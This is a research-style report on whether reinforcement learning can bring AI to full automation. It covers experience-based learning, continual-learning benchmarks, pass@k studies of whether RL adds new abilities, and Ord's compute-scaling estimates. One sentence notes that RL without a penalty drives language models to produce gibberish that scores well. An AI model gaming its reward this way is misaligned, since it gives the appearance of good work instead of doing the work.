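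In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that only imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. If developers had trained one on the thinking of 1,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events in religious terms, and it would have needed experiments to do better. But Silver and Sutton do not reject language models. Of the successes they cite, AlphaProof started from human proofs and DeepSeek's RL started from a pretrained model. They also count adapting to feedback within the context as RL, even when the parameters don't change. The paper's main claim is that experience will become the dominant source of improvement and eventually dwarf human data in scale.

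Silver has since raised over $1 billion, in April 2026, for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through RL without imitating human data, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported in June that the company had arranged to use Google's data centres to build what it calls "superlearners". By September it was valued at $5 billion and had given six new recruits the title of cofounder, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Transformer's article noted that the company had no product and probably would not have one for a long time. The funding suggests that investors have confidence in Silver, but his method has yet to face a comparable test outside games and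 mathematics.

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no set of training environments, however large, could prepare a model for every job, and Patel's conclusion holds even for developers with unlimited money to spend on them.

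### Reward-based pretraining

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that RL comes too late in training. A model can learn to predict text by exploiting superficial patterns, and RL may then be unable to stop it from relying on them. They compare current language models to AlphaGo, which learned to imitate human games before it began RL. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and became stronger.

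They make three proposals. Developers should use RL to teach models to reason from the very start, instead of training them to predict text. Training should begin with artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as simple logic games, and work up to natural language. Finally, models should keep their knowledge in a separate memory, while the part that reasons processes only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

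Starting with few symbols lets a model with no pretraining find its first successes by chance. If it chose at random among 40,000 tokens, it would hit on a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^46 attempts. With ten symbols, a ten-symbol answer would take about 10 billion attempts, and a three-symbol answer only 1,000.

Han and colleagues' clearest experiment used Go on a small 9×9 board. A program trained only by RL won every game against one that had imitated the top 100 human players. When the opponent had imitated people and then also had RL, the RL-only program won 66% or 92% of games, depending on the strength of a penalty that kept the opponent's play close to what it had learned by imitation. Han and colleagues expect the two methods to end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training. They argue that language models need such a penalty, because RL otherwise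 drives them to produce gibberish that scores well.

Go suits reinforcement learning without imitation. Every game has a winner, so even two programs that play at random produce successes to reinforce. A language model that writes random tokens, by contrast, almost never produces anything that deserves a reward.

Training a language model from scratch with RL was too difficult to test, so Han and colleagues took a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it to recognise perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When they trained it on answers without reasoning before applying RL, accuracy fell to 80%. This is a good reason to avoid such training, but it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining does harm, because both versions had been pretrained.

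Another experiment by Han and colleagues arguably counts against their own argument. They asked six language models to write very simple programs in obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. In a language with only eight commands, programs by OpenAI's o1 printed a two-letter word correctly about two-thirds of the time, while no other model managed more than 13%. Han and colleagues attribute o1's lead to its extensive RL, but o1 had that RL after pretraining, which is the order they want to replace. Still, o1 failed almost completely at sorting five items, so the experiment did find a weakness in the models of the time.

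If Han and colleagues' proposal is the only way to reach general intelligence, compute estimates would have to rise, because pretraining would no longer supply the first successes for RL to reinforce. They acknowledge that RL from scratch takes a lot of compute and might become infeasible for large models, and that skills learned on artificial tasks might not transfer to language.

### LeCun and Sutskever

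Before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said, as quoted in Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He objects mainly to how language models represent the world. He favours a system that compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts at that level, instead of predicting each word or pixel. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to work on such models.

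Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This implies that further progress will come from new ideas, but leaves open whether those ideas will replace language models or improve them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

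### Useful agents without the missing pieces

Recent progress in AI agents counts against some of these arguments. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By then, tens of thousands of others had begun using Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it could carry out substantial projects on its own.

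Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named, such as continual learning or an internal model of the world. The best explanation he has seen is that developers used more data, compute and RL, which made mistakes at each step rare enough that handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself.

One check on this is Patel's own forecast, in which he expected models to begin earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Patel had also cited the labs' revenue, which he put four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, as a sign that models were nowhere near as capable as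 those workers. At $200 billion, the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

Silver and Sutton's claim about the limits of human data also needs qualifying. In May 2026 an OpenAI language model disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry. It used no special mathematical tools, and the ingredients of its proof were already in the literature. A model that starts from human text can evidently combine existing knowledge to produce a new result.

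The success of coding agents shows that AI can be very useful before it learns on the job, but not that it can take over whole jobs. Patel had predicted that high revenue would arrive before AI could automate all knowledge work. Wiblin himself counts the agents' poor record at running real businesses as a reason to expect AGI later. He also thinks that some abilities, such as learning from few examples and original insight, may be hard to train with current methods. In his view, nobody outside the labs knows how much RL on checkable tasks helps with other work.

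METR's time horizon leaves out much of what Patel has in mind. As Wiblin points out, the people who set the human times were new to each codebase, and someone who worked on it every day might in some cases finish a 20-hour task in two hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would make up that tenfold disadvantage in about 13 months, so the need for such experience need not cause a long delay. The estimate fails if a job requires knowledge that no newcomer could pick up during the task.

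### Tests of learning from experience

Several tests in 2026 measured how much agents gain from context and notes. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared agents that kept their earlier experience with the same agents starting afresh on every problem. In one of six areas, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and it scores better if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a change to the database makes some of its knowledge wrong. The measure of learning is

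gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system achieved 25.4% by keeping its full history in context. Most systems designed to manage memories did worse. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history gained 20.1% for $18 a run, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% for $63. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

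Newer models also learn from experience, but this mainly makes them faster. In a November test, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that didn't by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with memory than without it. The speed is useful when time is short, but an employer also expects an experienced worker to do better work. Most of the comparisons used only one run with memory and one without.

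*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments from the same professional role, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of tasks. The scores therefore don't clearly show that the agent improved during a task, although later assignments may have been harder, which could have hidden some improvement.

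All three tests kept the models' parameters fixed, so they do not measure what the RL on the job that Greenblatt suggests would add. Developers can also train models on the *Continual Learning Exam* tasks. If RL on tasks like these made agents better at learning in workplaces they had never seen, it would be the kind of substitute that Patel's dilemma leaves out.

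## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If reinforcement learning (RL) only makes a model reliable at what pretraining has already taught it, more RL could never teach it a task that pretraining left out. Full automation would then depend on better pretraining, with RL as a finishing step. If RL can teach a model something new, it offers a separate way to automate the last tasks, and forecasters have to estimate how much RL those tasks require.

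Researchers test whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones by giving a model the same problems many times, before and after RL. Most of the problems the model solves after RL are ones it could already solve occasionally before. The exceptions tend to involve tasks that were rare in pretraining.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

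pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model (a model before RL) solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves the problems, while pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring how many of them it can solve at all.

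Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The model has become much more useful even though it can now solve fewer problems.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

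In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with RL-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In almost every comparison, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead with tens or hundreds of attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

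They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and measured its performance throughout training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
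| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

A model with hundreds of tries may reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six AIME problems. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

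Distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, including large k, as one would expect if new abilities have to come from outside the model. The base model also had plenty of ability that RL did not bring out. With each of the six RL algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

The training was fairly short, though. At 1,024 attempts per step, 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model also seems to have been overfitting. In the table, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450 but by only three on new ones, while its pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than four. Yue and colleagues left open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

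### Longer training on more varied tasks

NVIDIA researchers tried longer training in a 2025 project called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions (*Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's 2025 technical report).

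RL tends to make a model's answers increasingly similar, until it stops finding new solutions to reinforce. To prevent this, the team penalised the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty eventually held back useful changes too, so they periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model. They also dropped problems that the model always solved or always failed. Pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points on logic puzzles.

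According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL paper argues that prolonged RL can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even when sampled many times. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) adds that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, especially two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question. Several of the researchers work at NVIDIA. The table shows three of the puzzles, including two that the base model essentially never solved on its first try. The graph-colouring task is to colour 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour, and Boxnet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes.

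| Puzzle | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 | Base model, 4,096 | ProRL, 1 attempt | ProRL, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 0% | 29% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 36% | 86% | 18% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 21% | 31% | 10% | 44% |

The base model failed to solve about 70% of the graph-colouring questions in 256 attempts at each, but only 10% in 4,096, so stopping at 256 would have understated its abilities. On Boxnet, it scored 35% even with 16,384 attempts, against 49% for the RL-trained model, so RL may have added something there.

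Across all 3,404 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed 175 that the base model had solved. ProRL's supporters are right that long, varied RL turns nearly hopeless tasks into easy ones. But Wu and colleagues show that the base model could already solve most of those tasks, though very rarely, and that the model lost more solvable questions through training than it gained.

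Some of the loss may be avoidable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, point out that when a model makes only 16 attempts at a problem, correct solutions it doesn't produce can lose probability to the ones it does. In their simulations, this stopped with enough attempts. Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 512 also restarted progress in a ProRL model that had stalled after 3,000 steps.

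### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

All these experiments took the pretrained model as given. Varying the pretraining of large language models as well would cost too much, and their training text is so mixed that nobody can say where a particular ability came from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) avoided both problems by using chess.

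The researchers trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. In pretraining, the models predicted the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess. Each move was written as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check. The models then learned from examples to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, so they reasoned in chess moves instead of words. In RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if they found every move of the solution.

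To compare the two stages, Shen and colleagues took four model sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters and stopped the pretraining of each at 8 to 11 different points. They gave every version the same examples of reasoning, followed by 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. In total they ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Over the range they tested, the success rate on puzzles of middling difficulty followed a simple law:

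success after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute used for RL. C_ref is a reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives the success rate a model reaches with that much RL compute, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For example, if f were 40% and g were 5 percentage points, a model trained with a tenth of the reference RL compute would reach 35%.

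Pretraining loss predicted success after RL almost perfectly, with lower-loss models succeeding more often. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted success after a lot of RL better than it predicted success before any RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The correlation between that gain and the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84.

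This is good evidence that RL depends heavily on what comes before it, but it doesn't mean RL contributes nothing. The correlation compares models that had the same amount of RL, and every model improved with more. The best share of the budget for RL also rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When Shen and colleagues used their law to choose the best model size as well, RL's share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

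If RL took 28% of the compute for full automation, it would add 0.14 orders of magnitude to the total, a delay of three or four months at Davidson's average growth rate. This estimate is very rough because chess puzzles take few moves and give their result at once, and because the best share for RL was still rising at the end of the range.

More RL barely raised pass@16 in the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly, whereas more pretraining raised it. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found, and the chess models help explain why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call "tail discovery". But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, which cancelled much of the benefit.

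Tail discovery does not necessarily show a new ability, because the 5% threshold includes moves the model could already find before RL. A model that gives the right move a probability of 4% would play it at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, and almost certainly in 256 attempts, so it would already succeed when measured by pass@256. RL also taught the models to consider more alternatives at each point, but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

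Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in mathematics, with 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Lower loss again predicted higher success after RL, and versions trained on more tokens again improved faster. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that versions of a model with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

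In both of Shen and colleagues' experiments, though, the models had pretrained on the subject that RL then tested. A low loss on chess games is a sign of knowing chess, but a low loss on web text may be a much weaker sign of how well a model could learn to run a research project, since people rarely write down most of what that involves.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

The clearest cases of RL adding an ability come from tasks that pretraining hardly covers. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. Before RL, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and after several stages of RL it solved them all. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that works from images on mazes. Before RL, the model solved no mazes with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts,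 and after RL it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains how these results fit with the more sceptical ones. In controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were slightly harder than what the model could already do. Standard maths and coding benchmarks don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily. The last tasks to be automated are likely to be ones with little written about them. Pretraining will not have covered these heavily, but they may be too far beyond what the model can already do for RL to help.

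*Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) argues that the question of whether RL creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. In its artificial tasks, RL helped only when a model occasionally produced a complete solution. Mastering each component skill was not enough. After training on examples that combined those skills, models began to succeed occasionally, and RL then produced large gains.

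Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that very few examples can be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the problems at or just beyond a model's limit, showed the model a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL. After three rounds, pass@256 on competition mathematics was 9.8 points above the base models on average, whereas with ordinary RL it was half a point below. Some of this gain came from the stronger model's solutions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that new abilities come from search, interaction or new information, and that RL is one part of the system that uses them.

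RL without a teacher may also add more than pass@k suggests. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem solved in one of eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to fail other problems it could solve before. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

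Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but these gains were hidden because it stopped solving a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The usual advantages would all be zero when every attempt fails, so they used a formula that makes the failed attempts less likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 by 10 points on the 2025 AIME, which is only three questions, and the gains on the other three benchmarks were half a point or less.

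The most thorough recent study found little evidence that RL adds abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL-trained models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the gains came from finishing more answers within the token limit or getting more of the finished answers right. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries but the RL-trained model solved added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting those where the reverse happened. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model solved, about five (3.5%) still appeared to show a new ability when Yang sampled more answers or read the reasoning.

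Those models had little room to improve in this way. They had already learned to reason from stronger models before RL began, their RL was almost entirely on mathematics, and all but two had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Leading developers use much larger models and far more RL, and nobody has published a comparable test of theirs.

Agents may be different, because they can get new information from their surroundings. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and after three rounds of RL it did better in two attempts than the base model did in 16. Yue and colleagues had named this kind of interaction as a possible way past the limits they found. But 16 attempts is a weak test, because an agent that succeeds one time in 50 has a 72% chance of failing all of them. Many abilities that look new when the base model gets only 16 attempts may therefore have been rare.

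### One success in a million

The question has no useful answer if taken literally. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A language model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so any problem with a written answer is already inside every model's boundary and RL could not add it.

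In practice, the boundary between new and existing abilities depends on how many attempts researchers can run. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that problem is below about one in 2,700. Many tests also exclude the least likely tokens when generating answers, which can rule out an unusual solution no matter how many attempts the model makes.

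An ability that appears once in a million attempts has no practical use. At the $7.50 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues expected for a leading RL task, one success would cost $7.5 million on average, and the user would need a way to recognise it among the failures. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, the user gains an ability that in practice did not exist before, though a researcher who sampled the model enough times before RL could still say that RL had only brought it out.

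Reinforcement learning can make a model able to complete a new task by making it more reliable at steps it can already do some of the time. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Real steps may not combine so neatly, given what *Primitives and Paths* found about component skills.

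RL also can't easily work on such a task directly. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and makes 16 attempts at a time, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) points out that even with a success rate of one in a thousand, it may take 10,000 or more attempts per problem to get a stable signal.

RL could be a separate bottleneck even if it only brings out existing abilities, because the compute it needs depends on how often the model already succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs, on average, 10,000 times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds once in a hundred, and so 10,000 times as much RL compute for that task. But RL that adds a new ability could take little compute if it builds on easier skills the model already has.

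For a forecast, then, how often a pretrained model succeeds at the hardest tasks before RL begins matters more than whether an ability counts as new. Nobody knows that rate for a task like running a long research project, and measuring it would be expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand tries takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. At $1,500 for an attempt of 100 million tokens, testing a single task would cost about $4.5 million.

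## How much performance more reinforcement learning compute buys

If RL works mostly by making rare successes common, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly a model improves as its developer spends more on RL. OpenAI's charts of its first reasoning models imply a gain of about 16 percentage points on a mathematics competition for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Public experiments on smaller models suggest that the rate depends heavily on the training method and that each method limits how far performance can rise. The early increases were cheap because RL began as a tiny part of the training budget. RL is now a large part of that budget, so the next tenfold increase will cost far more.

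### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on the AIME competition. One plotted the score against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute the model used to answer each question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold range.

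Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes of the two lines. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Per order of magnitude, that is

inference: 60 points ÷ 2 = 30 points

RL: 33 points ÷ 2 = 16.5 points

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, treats the slope for RL compute as half the slope for inference compute. RL then needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. The 10,000 is a rough figure, since calculating directly from the rounded scores gives about 4,300.

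A chart from the launch of o3, a later model, covers four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. Over that range, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, close to the first estimate.

Ord also checked the rule by comparing models. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, ten times as much RL should be worth about three times as much inference. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. Ord found a similar saving between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, which test fixing bugs in real software and answering graduate-level science questions. This comparison is weaker because he had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in RL.

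Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too thin for a firm conclusion. Each line on OpenAI's charts has few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch also objected that the original charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, but OpenAI later published a version with relative compute marked, which confirmed the hundredfold range. All the training curves come from one company and one kind of test. Other developers' models are about as good as OpenAI's, which Ord takes as a sign that none of them gets much better returns, but they may have used more or less RL to get there.

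Comparisons between models also mix the effect of RL compute with other causes. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so better pretraining probably doesn't explain the gains. But OpenAI presumably also improved its training tasks and algorithms, in which case the extra compute alone achieved less than the slope suggests. A developer that keeps improving its methods could still match or beat the slope, and Epoch AI thinks this has probably happened since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it cost so little.

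### Longer answers

Ord thinks RL helped mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. When both wrote answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from its ability to use answers about 30 times as long. He estimates that RL added around 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while the longer answers made them about 30 times as expensive to run at their best.

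A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If the hardest tasks need ever longer answers, AI might be able to do a job years before it can do so profitably. Davidson's definition of full automation requires it to be profitable, so high inference costs could delay it even after training has succeeded.

Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by allowing longer outputs, but doubts that the cost will stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Overall, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task whose inference costs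 100 times what anyone will pay would become affordable in two to three years. The estimate may be too optimistic for real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

By July 2026, Wiblin listed the finding that inference scaling "wasn't as big as believed" as one of the year's seven main pieces of evidence about AGI timelines. He cited an article by Anders Cairns Woodruff, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. The finding is compatible with Ord's comparison of the two Claude models, because answers can become much longer while the price per token falls, leaving users paying about the same. Longer answers probably explain much of the first jump from ordinary to reasoning models, but the 2026 evidence is against the idea that each later improvement has required a matching rise in cost.

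The ratio of 10,000 to 100 applies only to tasks that a model can already solve by thinking for longer. Epoch AI notes that RL has also made models able to do tasks, including many in METR's tests, that earlier versions could not do with any amount of inference compute. Developers can't use more inference compute in place of RL for those tasks, and the last tasks to be automated seem likely to be of this kind.

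### How much a rollout can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord had already given a theoretical reason to expect poor returns, based on how much information a model receives for each token it processes.

In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits of information at each position, which is what it takes to identify the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A partly trained model can already predict most of that information from the context, so it learns less, about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining by one estimate. One rough check on this estimate is that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its parameters for every token of training text.

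In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the whole rollout provides at most one bit. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives an average of one bit of information when the model has a 50% chance of success, but only 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%. Rollouts for o1-era models probably ran to over 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a rollout uses a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, which is at least 30,000 times as much as in the first case and 3 million times as much as in the second.

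He warns that the numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL, though probably by only a few useful bits. The bits also differ in value, since much of pretraining goes toward learning details such as the exact wording of web forum comments.

The argument also doesn't directly explain the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts. If RL always yielded a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be four orders of magnitude further to the right but just as steep. The slope would fall only if RL became less informative as training proceeded.

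That can happen when answers grow longer during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. Suppose their length rises in proportion to the number of updates. Total compute then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. The information argument could therefore explain part of Ord's result, but only while answers keep getting longer.

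### A million-fold increase for one GPT generation

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. He converted this increase first into inference compute and then into RL compute. Jones (2021), who worked with board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) both estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation takes six, or a million times as much RL compute.

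Errors in the two conversions multiply. If RL needs only one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, the estimate falls from a million to about 32,000. If inference compute is also as effective as training compute per order of magnitude, it falls to 1,000. The million-fold figure could therefore easily be too high by a factor of 30, and perhaps by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has measured the conversion directly by comparing extra pretraining with extra RL on the same model across a broad range of real work.

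Ord illustrates the figure with xAI, which trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. Once RL dominates the budget, a million-fold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. Even a thousandfold increase would be beyond any developer for several years.

### ScaleRL's S-shaped curve

OpenAI has not published the data behind its charts, but Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published a much more detailed set of experiments in October 2025. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that a program could check. Every 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each.

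After a rapid early rise, the share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL, R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

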